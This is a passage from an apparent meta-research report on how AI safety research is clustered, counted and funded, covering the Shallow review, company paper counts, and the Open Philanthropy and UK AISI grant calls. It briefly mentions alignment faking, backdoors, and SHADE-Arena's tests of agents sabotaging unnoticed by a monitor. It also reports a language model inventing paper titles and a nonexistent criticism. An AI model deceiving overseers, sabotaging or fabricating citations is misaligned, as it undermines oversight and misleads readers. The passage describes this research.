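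Some algorithms find the number of clusters themselves, but researchers still have to decide how small a cluster can be. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) set the minimum at 50 for papers from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, which produced 113 topics and left 33.5% of the papers unassigned. A minimum of 50 could easily hide a young agenda. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort 2,328 conference papers on safety into 17 subdomains that people had chosen. The model put only nine in the control subdomain, too few to form a cluster under the minimum used for ICLR.

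Software can also name the clusters. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) divided research on language models into 50 clusters and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash name each one. A short, definite name can make loosely related papers look like a research programme.

Maps of the results can also mislead. IAIFI's *Research Landscape*, an interactive map from an institute for AI and physics, warns that t-SNE, a popular mapping method, places clusters arbitrarily in relation to each other. Two agendas side by side on such a map may therefore have little in common.

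### Five clusters in 2022

Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) applied these methods to AI alignment in *Researching Alignment Research*, a project they began at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field. According to their forum post, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, they started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020, added articles by hand, and analysed the two largest sources, the Alignment Forum and arXiv. They turned titles and abstracts into vectors with a model called SPECTER, reduced the number of dimensions with UMAP, and grouped the articles with k-means, using the elbow method to settle on five clusters. They named the clusters by skimming the articles and considering what each cluster's most prolific authors usually worked on.

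- Agent alignment is about AI that acts in an environment, usually after training on rewards.
- Alignment foundations is about the concepts and formal theory behind the field.
- Tool alignment is about AI that turns an input into an output, as language models did at the time.
- AI governance is about how humanity can best manage the arrival of advanced AI.
- Value alignment is about learning people's preferences and stopping AI from acting against them.

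The foundations cluster contained most of the field's seminal work but had little connection to the agent and tool clusters. A few researchers wrote much of it, mostly on the Alignment Forum. The team saw this as support for an existing view that foundational research was insular.

Some of that isolation probably came from how Kirchner and colleagues had collected and processed the texts. They later trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's AI section, keeping papers that scored above 75%, a threshold they chose partly by skimming the results. When they added these papers to the map, the five clusters stayed in distinct regions, but some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment filled in. They also acknowledge that the different formats of forum posts and arXiv papers affect their vectors. Most foundations work consisted of forum posts, so its format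 may have helped to set it apart.

### Citation and co-author networks

The other main route ignores the wording. Researchers draw a network in which each paper is a point, with a link wherever one paper cites another. They can also make each researcher a point and link people who have written a paper together. A program can then search for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. A common measure of this is modularity:

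*Q* = sum over all groups of [share of links inside the group − (share of link ends in the group)²]

Suppose a network has 100 links, with 40 inside each of two groups and 20 between them. Each group has half the link ends, so *Q* = (0.40 − 0.25) + (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30. *Q* would be zero if the groups had only as many links inside them as chance would predict.

Text and citations are not always independent evidence. SPECTER's developers trained it to give similar vectors to papers that cite each other, so the 2022 clusters may partly reflect citations between papers.

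In work on AI safety, researchers have mostly used networks to measure the connections between two fields chosen in advance, safety and ethics, rather than letting a program find the groups.

### The divide between safety and ethics

AI ethics studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often AI ethics researchers write papers with AI safety researchers. They chose co-authorship over citations because it shows direct collaboration, whereas people cite papers for many reasons.

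One study gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. Each paper's score was the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and each author's score combined the scores of their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

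That figure probably makes the two fields look more distinct than they are. By the keyword scores, 51% of these authors had done at least some work in both. Someone who had worked only in one field could not have shared a paper with someone who had worked only in the other, so every co-authorship between the fields must involve someone who had worked in both. The calculation therefore seems to have assigned such people to one field or the other.

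Co-authors have similar scores partly because they share papers. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the authors' labels, and found that chance could not explain it. But shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from shared papers, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% is due to them.

They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide. Their evidence on distance is more convincing. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks.

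Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied references instead of collaboration. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to check the full text of nearly all the papers for references to the other field, and found none in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

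The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Scores below 3 counted as low.

| | Low combination | High combination |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Coexistence: 72 papers |
| High engagement | Confrontation: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |

When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, they agreed only modestly with the model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the lower figures are a better measure of independent agreement. Some disengagement also comes from specialisation, since a paper about circuits inside a language model has little reason to discuss fairness in hiring.

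Researchers in the two fields engage with each other's work mainly on questions of values. Methods for learning what people want appear in about 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontational ones, but in only 10% of the disengaged papers. A paper may use such a method to ask whose values an AI should follow, or may argue that no single target could represent everyone. None of the bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, a topic in 20% of the disengaged papers.

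In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. They had a language model assign each of 69,290 conference papers a single main focus. Of the 2,182 papers it classed as safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

This result depends heavily on the definitions given to the model, which Silva and Oduro call their main design decision. They defined safety by misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, and put discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly have counted as safety. They took the safety definition from established usage, and this exclusion is part of what they are criticising. However, the count can't provide independent evidence of the exclusion. Another finding doesn't depend on the boundary between safety and ethics. Of the 254 papers focused on race, 55% appeared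 at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers.

### Why the Shallow review kept its own headings

In 2025 the Shallow review's team tried using an AI to revise the taxonomy by working up from the papers. *Methodology* reports that the results "weren't very good". It also mentions a disappointing automated clustering, which may have been the same attempt. The team did not explain what went wrong, but there are several likely reasons. It was still considering more specialised vectors and t-SNE.

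Researchers' wording often depends on the community they belong to. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, an older field, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. If two communities use different names for the same method, a program that compares their abstracts may put it in two clusters. In work on biological weapons, papers on filtering training data and papers on unlearning use many of the same words, so the program could group them together, even though the seven families put filtering under data and most unlearning under control.

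Families defined by purpose are even harder for a program to identify, because authors don't always state their purpose. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), human labellers looked for what researchers were trying to align AI with and found no clear target in 69 papers. A program that reads only abstracts has even less information.

Clustering can also split up papers that share a method, as it did in a related field. *Whose fairness?* (2026) compared four clusters of 692 abstracts on AI bias with five domains that people had assigned. One cluster held 87.0% of the papers on health. But papers on graph-based fairness, which concerns data arranged as networks, were spread over all four clusters, with no more than 47.4% in any of them. The study attributes this to graph-based fairness being a method that people use on many subjects. Something similar could happen to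 activation engineering, which researchers use to study honesty, refusal and awareness of being tested.

Many agendas also have few papers. The 2025 review has about 70 agendas and 800 links, or roughly 11 links per agenda, and inoculation prompting has only three papers. Groups this small are hard to distinguish from chance. K-means also puts each paper in exactly one cluster, which the review does not do.

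The reviewers may have judged the computer's groupings somewhat too harshly because they already had a taxonomy in mind, and an unfamiliar grouping can look wrong even when it reflects a real pattern. Still, other researchers have also been reluctant to rely on clusters alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used automatically generated topics and word networks to explore the papers they studied, then developed their categories by hand over three rounds.

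### Comparing the clusters with the seven families

The five clusters from 2022 only loosely match the seven families. The table is a judgement based on the cluster descriptions, not a count of papers.

| Family | Closest cluster in 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Alignment foundations | Reappears |
| Sociotechnical work | AI governance; some value alignment | Partly reappears |
| Control | Agent, tool and value alignment | Splits |
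| Understanding models | Perhaps tool alignment | No cluster of its own |
| Scalable oversight | Perhaps value or tool alignment | Dissolves |
| Safer architectures | None | Dissolves |
| Data | None | Dissolves |

Theory probably survived as a group because its researchers shared a vocabulary, a forum and a small circle of colleagues. Control had none of these, and although its purpose applies equally to game-playing agents and chatbots, papers about the two use very different words.

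The clusters also distinguished AI that acts from AI that only answers, which the seven families do not. This distinction was useful in 2022, when most work on agents involved systems trained on rewards in games or simulations. Now that companies deploy language models as agents, the same paper could belong to both clusters.

A new analysis would probably find different groups. Interpretability was the largest of the 17 subdomains in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, and it has distinctive terms such as "circuit analysis", so it would probably form at least one cluster. Theory might not form one, since foundations and strategy together fell from 67% of the events in the field's history in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

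Tuning models on human feedback, the largest part of the control family, poses a harder problem because researchers would have to decide whether it still counted as safety research before the program could group anything. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that papers on tuning rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as the method became standard practice in machine learning. If researchers included all of those papers, tuning would dominate the map, but if they kept only papers that mention safety, most of the work on tuning would disappear from it.

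## Counting papers, people and money by family

People often compare families of research by size, and a small one can look neglected. The Shallow review gives figures for outputs and staff, and in 2024 it also gave some for money. A family's rank can differ between these measures, and every figure depends on where the reviewers drew the boundaries between families.

### Outputs in the 2025 review

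Arb Research gives the number of outputs for each of the 74 research agendas in its 2025 review. The table adds up these numbers by family.

| Family in 2025 | Agendas | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 28.8% |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 26.2% |
| Evals | 12 | 183 | 23.7% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8.4% |
| Multi-agent first | 6 | 62 | 8.0% |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 3.2% |
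| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 1.7% |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 100% |

The section on companies has about 50 more outputs, but many of them also appear under an agenda.

Even without that section, the total of 772 includes repeats. At least seven works appear twice within black-box safety, so that family has at most about 215 different works. There are also small counting mistakes, such as the heading for hyperstition studies, which gives four outputs when the list below it has five.

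A few large agendas account for much of the difference between families. Redteams has 57 outputs, 31% of all those in the evals family. Sparse coding, the search for separate concepts in a model's activations, has 44, more than the 38 in the "make AI solve it" and safety by construction families combined.

### Moving a boundary

The five agendas in "better data" have 24 outputs. As a separate family, data would be the second smallest, just behind "make AI solve it". Two more agendas could reasonably join it: data attribution, which has 12 outputs and is currently under white-box safety, and the protection of open-weight models, which has five and relies mainly on changes to pretraining data. Adding both would bring the total to 41 outputs, or slightly fewer if any paper appears twice, an increase of up to 71% from reclassification alone.

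The "make AI solve it" family can grow in the same way. Arb Research put an agenda called "black-box make-AI-solve-it", which has 12 outputs, under black-box safety. Six of those outputs have "debate" or "weak-to-strong generalization" in their titles, and both of these are agendas in the "make AI solve it" family. Moving all 12 would increase that family by 48%, from 25 outputs to 37, but shrink black-box safety by only 5%, from 222 to 210. Boundaries therefore matter most for small families, which are also the ones people are most likely to call neglected.

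A fairer comparison would give each small family a range. The one below uses boundary changes that the agenda descriptions could justify.

| Family | Narrow boundary | As listed | Broad boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 16, without synthetic data | 24 | 45, with data attribution, open-weight models and unlearning before or during pretraining |
| Make AI solve it | 18, with only oversight | 25 | 45, with the black-box agenda and synthetic data |
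| Safety by construction | 7, without brain-like AGI | 13 | 17, with proofs about safety processes |

Depending on where the boundaries are drawn, the data family could be less than half or more than twice the size of "make AI solve it", so we can't tell from these counts which of the two gets less attention. The evidence that safety by construction gets less attention is stronger, because even with a broad boundary it has only 17 outputs, about as many as the other two have with narrow ones.

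The example shows that a family can look neglected because of where its boundary lies. But 45 outputs might still be far too few, so the example doesn't show that researchers are giving data enough attention. Calling a family neglected also requires judging how useful more work on it would be, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

Which family is largest also depends on how the boundaries are drawn. In 2024, Arb Research put interpretability and evals under "understand existing models" and activation engineering under control. If it had kept that arrangement, "understand existing models" would have 370 outputs in 2025, or 48% of the total, and black-box safety, now the largest family, would have 237.

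Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas and 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and concluded that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. The Shallow review's counts can't be used to check this because the reviewers leave policy out.

### Estimates of staff

The reviewers have to guess how many people work on each agenda, and they don't explain how they reach each number. Counting people may therefore be no better than counting papers, even though one paper can take a week and another a year.

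*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives 1,000 or more full-time equivalents for iterative alignment, and the figure a year later is more than 500. Both figures are minimums, and 1,200 would fit either, so staffing may not have fallen. The entry also became narrower in 2025, when OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment moved to a separate agenda on model specifications and constitutions, which has no staff estimate. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

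The 2024 reviewers counted nine people working on AI control, in an entry that named only researchers at Redwood. The 2025 entry covers Redwood and four other organisations and gives an estimate of 5 to 50 people. That range is too wide to show whether the agenda grew, since its low end is below the 2024 count.

Adding up the staff estimates by family makes them even less certain. The three agendas in "safety by construction" total between 12 and 115 people, and the six in "multi-agent first" total between 40 and 65. The second family has almost five times as many outputs as the first, but it could have more or fewer staff. Eleven of the 74 agendas, including debate and agent foundations, have no staff estimate of their own.

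People can also work on several agendas. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" name many of the same researchers, and each has an estimate of 30 to 60 people. Adding the estimates gives 60 to 120, but the true total would be 30 to 60 if the same people worked on both.

It is also unclear who counts as safety staff. The 2024 reviewers had a figure of 80 people in safety systems at OpenAI, but noted that many of them worked on preventing offensive language and copyright violations. That work makes a product safer in the ordinary sense, but it is outside the review's scope, so including those people would overstate the size of the safety workforce. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, but this share also depends on who is counted.

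### Money in the 2024 review

The 2024 reviewers hoped to show funders what others had already paid for and how much they had paid, but admitted that this "proves to be hard". They listed publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 where they could.

| Entry | Listed amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4 billion | The whole company ("safety fraction unknown") |
| Center for AI Safety | $9.8 million | A whole organisation |
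| AI control evaluations | $6.4 million | One agenda |
| Interpretability at EleutherAI | $2.6 million | Apparently more than one agenda |
| Keeping written reasoning informative | $505,000 | The organisation of the one person working on it |
| Assistance games | More than $1,500 | Whatever the reviewers could find |

A total would be meaningless because it depends so heavily on what share of Anthropic's $4 billion investment went to safety. The other amounts in the review add up to roughly $100 million. Anthropic would match that by spending 2.5% of its $4 billion on safety, and spending 10% would come to four times as much.

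The comparison is still flawed without Anthropic. About three-quarters of the remaining money is under "miscellaneous", mostly in entries for whole organisations. The reviewers had no way to divide a general grant between areas such as evaluations and interpretability. EleutherAI's $2.6 million appears again under another agenda, which received "some fraction" of it. One reader also noticed that the accompanying spreadsheet had two rows with much the same data for the Center for AI Safety, so anyone adding up the column could have counted its money twice.

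The distortion is clearest in the "make AI solve it" family, where no entry lists a funding amount because much of the work took place inside companies that did not announce separate budgets for it. A chart of the 2024 figures would show no funding for debate or weak-to-strong generalization, although Google was funding debate and researchers at Google and OpenAI were working on weak-to-strong generalization. It would also show no funding for iterative alignment, the largest agenda by staff. Independent groups that rely on public grants would look much better funded by comparison.

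The 2025 entries still name funders but have no line for amounts, though a few figures remain, such as more than $1 million for emergent misalignment. Without that line, readers lose some useful detail, particularly about small groups, but are less tempted to add up numbers that measure different things.

### Research at three companies, 2022 to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on work that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They searched the companies' websites, and searched arXiv for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, assigned each to the category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

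They also considered why a company might do each kind of research. It might improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its AI more useful. They then made tentative forecasts.

| Category | Papers | Share | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
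| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little growth |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little growth |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Little growth |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

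The first four categories contain 86% of the papers. Robustness means performing acceptably even on unusual or hostile inputs. Model organisms are AI systems that researchers build with a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study that fault.

"Enhancing human feedback" includes debate as well as ordinary preference tuning. Debate is therefore in the largest category here, while the 2025 Shallow review puts it in a family with 3% of the outputs. A reader who relied on these totals, without counting the papers on debate itself, could conclude from the first list that companies were already giving debate plenty of attention, or from the second that hardly anyone was.

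The zero for multi-agent safety came partly from the search method. DeepMind had published *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but papers on it did not meet the criteria, for example because their titles lacked the right keywords. The zero for control probably reflected the state of the field better, because Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly about control, from Redwood.

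An earlier version of the study wrongly excluded some papers because of faulty code. The corrected version still gives slightly inconsistent counts of interpretability papers, with 19 in the main results and 17 in a passage noting that Anthropic produced 12 of them. Anthropic produced most of them on either count, so the category's 24% share is weak evidence about the other two companies.

These figures are more than two years old, and some of the gaps have narrowed. Control research has grown somewhat, as forecast. By 2025, Arb Research listed a control team at Anthropic and a group at Google DeepMind that works on control and alignment evaluations. Anthropic's outputs that year included *SHADE-Arena*, which tests whether AI agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing.

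The forecast for model organisms looks too pessimistic. Delaney and colleagues thought companies might avoid the work because building a deceptive AI could alarm the public, encourage regulation or count against them in court, though they expected that Anthropic might continue anyway because its researchers had pioneered the approach. In 2025 Anthropic's list included a study of lie detection on "a diverse suite of dishonest models", and OpenAI's included research on emergent misalignment, which involves training models to misbehave. Perhaps these companies cared less about the reputational risk than Delaney and colleagues assumed, or decided that understanding the problem justified the risk.

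Arb Research names DeepMind among the funders of several multi-agent safety agendas, but those entries don't show how much of the work DeepMind's own staff did.

The change can't be measured by comparing the two sets of counts, because Arb Research includes blog posts, company policies and software, which Delaney and colleagues would not have counted as papers. Arb Research's entries for the three companies have about 47 outputs from a single year, or about 3.9 a month, compared with 80 over 31 months, or 2.6 a month, in the earlier study.

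### What the counts leave out

Companies may keep safety research private because it could help competitors build better products or help attackers get around a safeguard, or because researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness work is especially likely to stay private, so its true share may be larger than 13%. Interpretability work is safer to publish, which makes its share look larger by comparison.

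The 2025 review shows a similar contrast. It lists six outputs and an estimated staff of more than 100 for safeguards such as filters and monitors. For sparse coding, it lists 44 outputs and 50 to 100 people, at least seven times as many outputs per person if these estimates are roughly right. The most likely explanation is that many people who work on safeguards are protecting a company's products, while sparse coding produces results that suit a paper or forum post.

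Document counts also depend on how a team publishes its work. According to Arb Research, much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the reports of about 60 pages that it publishes with new models. A system card might contain tests of deception, hacking and biological knowledge but count as one document, while another team could publish the same tests as five papers.

A larger number of outputs also doesn't mean that an approach is working. Sparse coding was the second-largest agenda by outputs in 2025, the same year that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave it lower priority. The team's report on its negative results counts as one output, as a breakthrough would. It is reasonable to list such reports, since other researchers need to know what failed, but a method can seem to be thriving when many teams are publishing reasons to doubt it.

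### Errors in the entries

The counts also depend on accurate entries. In 2025 the reviewers listed three outputs by AE Studio, a consultancy that tries out overlooked safety ideas. A commenter from AE Studio reported that the links were correct but the titles appeared to be invented, though they sounded plausible because they combined themes from the company's real work. The same entry listed a published criticism that did not seem to exist, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had made these up and nobody had noticed, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

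It is unclear whether the reviewers have corrected the entry. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, a page on the review's website, attributes three papers to AE Studio, but replacing the invented titles with real ones would not change that number.

At least one other entry has similar mistakes. Arb Research credits a paper on inoculation prompting to Nevan Wichers and colleagues under the inoculation prompting agenda, but to Said Boulite and colleagues under synthetic data. The synthetic data entry has eight papers and names eight researchers, including Wichers, but none of those researchers is listed as the first author of any of the papers. Software seems to have filled in the authors incorrectly. When a reader asked how much AI had helped with the post, a reply on behalf of the reviewers said they had written all of it themselves. That could be true of the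 descriptions even if a program supplied some titles and authors.

These errors probably have little effect on the totals, because a real paper with the wrong title or author still counts as one output. They matter more to someone using the review to find a paper, contact a researcher or learn what critics think of an agenda. The invented criticism is the worst error, because a reader could hold it against AE Studio without finding out that nobody made it.

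## How funders use research groupings

Funders that invite proposals usually list the research areas they will fund. A funder could use this list to decide which projects are eligible, divide its budget, choose experts to review proposals, and spot areas that nobody is working on. In AI safety, there is good evidence only that funders use these lists to decide eligibility.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

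In Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research on AI safety, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. The call had 21 research areas in five "rough clusters":

- adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make an AI follow rules reliably and another looks for cases where it breaks them (five areas)
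- sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training (five)
- model transparency (seven)
- "trust from first principles", which means predicting an AI's behaviour without having to understand it in every detail (two)
- alternative approaches (two)

Open Philanthropy starred eight areas that it especially wanted to fund, six of them in the first two clusters. It marked three others with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for them: more transparent architectures, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. It advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally pick one with a star, so it was trying to influence what people worked on as well as sort their proposals.

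In a separate guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) set conditions for particular areas. Projects on alternatives to adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that made it misbehave, had to improve the behaviour of a single model. A monitor placed around the model didn't qualify, though Open Philanthropy hoped to fund some work on monitors under "control evaluations". For unlearning, researchers had to show that even an attacker with full access to the model's weights couldn't recover the removed information, so a project that tested its method only by asking the model questions would not have been eligible.

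Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its awards by area.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divided the field differently, by academic discipline. It started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own. This makes sense for a funder that wants people from outside the field, such as economists, who know their own discipline but may not know whether their work counts as scalable oversight.

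The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad", and gave information theory, game theory and cognitive science as examples. The subjects vary, but every project has to help either stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions they may attempt, or design systems that don't attempt them. The first goal is close to AI control, and the second is closer to what most people mean by alignment.

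According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications. By then new partners had brought the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all the money went to those 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each. UK AISI published a list of the winners but doesn't seem to have said how much went to each research area.

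The UK government announced the Alignment Project's awards in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and said that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI now says on the project's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### How categories affect grants

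Both funders used categories to decide what research was eligible, but were less strict about who could apply. The Alignment Project accepted universities, non-profits and companies, and Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" its topics.

There is less evidence that funders use categories to divide a budget. Neither of these two funders announced a sum for each area, but both divided money between separate calls. Open Philanthropy had one call for technical research, another for tests of AI capabilities, and a third for governance. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists six subject areas for the governance call, including law and international governance. *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that UK AISI separately gave 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for protecting critical infrastructure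 and other systems that society depends on. The boundary between two calls may therefore matter more than the boundaries within either one, because it determines which funds a project competes for.

Categories may also determine who reads a proposal. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants chose the one research area that their project was mostly about. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned "Research Sponsor", before a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals. The institute probably used the chosen area to match applicants with sponsors, but it has not said so. Each organisation in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria.

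Open Philanthropy said that its research areas were biased towards those its grant evaluators knew and were not meant as a list of the most important ones. An area could therefore be missing simply because nobody on the staff had worked on it.

Some funders want help finding gaps. In April 2026 the US National Academies held a meeting on research priorities for securing AI at the request of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science (National Academies, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026). But there seems to be no public record of a funder making a grant because a grouping had revealed a gap.

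### Which families have a call

The table matches the seven families to Open Philanthropy's areas and to the three projects that UK AISI chose to describe. The placements are approximate, and the other 57 projects may well fill the blanks in the last column.

| Family | Open Philanthropy's technical call | Alignment Project example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models | Most of model transparency; much of sophisticated misbehaviour | None described |
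| Control | Most of adversarial machine learning; activation monitoring | A training method with more predictable results |
| Safer architectures | More transparent architectures (high bar) | Scientist AI |
| Data | No area | Part of Scientist AI |
| Scalable oversight | No area of its own; debate comes under control evaluations | None described |
| Theory | Why models generalise as they do; estimating rare misbehaviour; conceptual work (high bar) | None described |
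| Sociotechnical work | No area | Rules and incentives for deployed AI |

Open Philanthropy's call for proposals covered the data family least well. A proposal to filter training data would have had to compete as work outside the list of research areas. The "backdoors" area dealt with models that misbehave when they meet a hidden trigger, but projects on defences there had to assume that the attacker controlled the model's weights, which ruled out preventing the backdoor by keeping poisoned examples out of the training data. The unlearning area was about removing information from a model that already had it.

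Timing may partly explain this. Applications closed in April 2025, and the Shallow review had no section on data until that December. The Alignment Project has since paid for some work on data as part of another project. It funds a version of Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, that tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it.

Open Philanthropy's technical call had no area for sociotechnical work, and the governance call covered only part of the family. *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* describes a smaller programme that did include sociotechnical work, under safe multi-agent scenarios. Its fund of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year also covers three other areas, so the sociotechnical share could be small. The other areas are security, neurotechnology, and automating research and forecasting. The Shallow reviewers would probably put the last of these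 under "make AI solve it".

Support for research on safer architectures depends heavily on the funder. Open Philanthropy discouraged applicants from proposing new architectures, while UK AISI listed Scientist AI first among its examples. ARIA, one of the partners in the Alignment Project, runs a programme on mathematical guarantees.

### The IAPS survey

Funders who want to choose areas systematically could ask experts to rank them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports one such attempt by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. (This is Joe O'Brien, not the O'Brien who led the experiment on data filtering.) The team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers that the team had picked as examples of the areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

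The survey had 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. Respondents chose the categories they knew and said how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each sub-area:

- Importance: solving its core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

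The team then multiplied the averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. These five came top:

| Sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
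| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

With so few raters, one person can change the ranking. If one of the three people who rated the top sub-area's importance had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", its average importance would have been 4.33 and its promise score 18.4, and it would have ranked sixth. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

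#### How the units shape the ranking

Three of the top five sub-areas are tests for dangerous capabilities. If the team had combined them into one, two other sub-areas would have moved into the top five. The finding that six of the top ten are about evaluating dangerous capabilities also depends on how finely the team divided evaluations.

A funder who ranked whole categories instead of sub-areas would also favor different work. The top sub-area belongs to a category on learning, reasoning and scaling, whose three ranked sub-areas have an average promise of 15.8. One of them, on the theoretical limits of the Transformer design that most language models use, lowers the average with a score of 8.56. The category of evaluations for particular domains would rank higher, because its only ranked sub-areas are the three tests, which average 19.8.

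The size of a unit also affects how tractable it looks. "Formal verification of AI systems" is practically a field, while "cyber evaluations" is one kind of test. An extra $10 million should make a more noticeable difference to cyber evaluations, which scored 4.25 for tractability, compared with 3.09 for formal verification. IAPS acknowledges that its definition of tractability counts against research that needs more time or money. Controlling access to a model's weights, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. IAPS listed areas like this separately and recommended larger programmes for them over two to five years.

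Nobody rated every sub-area, so the ranking compares ratings from different sets of people. Five sub-areas about groups of AI agents are in the top 18, and no more than seven people rated any of them. These were probably mostly the same people, because respondents chose whole categories to rate. A few enthusiasts could therefore move a whole category up the ranking, and because the survey was anonymous, IAPS couldn't check whether people had favoured their own work.

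Averages can also hide disagreement. Research on verifiable AI architectures, which includes guaranteed-safe AI, had the same promise score as access control, 13.06, but its 12 raters disagreed more than those of any other sub-area. Its middling score combines the ratings of some who evidently thought it very valuable and others who saw little use in it.

IAPS dropped 29 sub-areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. They include everything under fairness, ethics, accountability and privacy, along with tests of whether AI can automate AI research. A funder who saw only the ranking could mistake this lack of ratings for a low priority. IAPS also left out governance and "sociotechnical factors" from the start, although some topics it kept, such as how to reconcile different people's values, would belong to the sociotechnical family.

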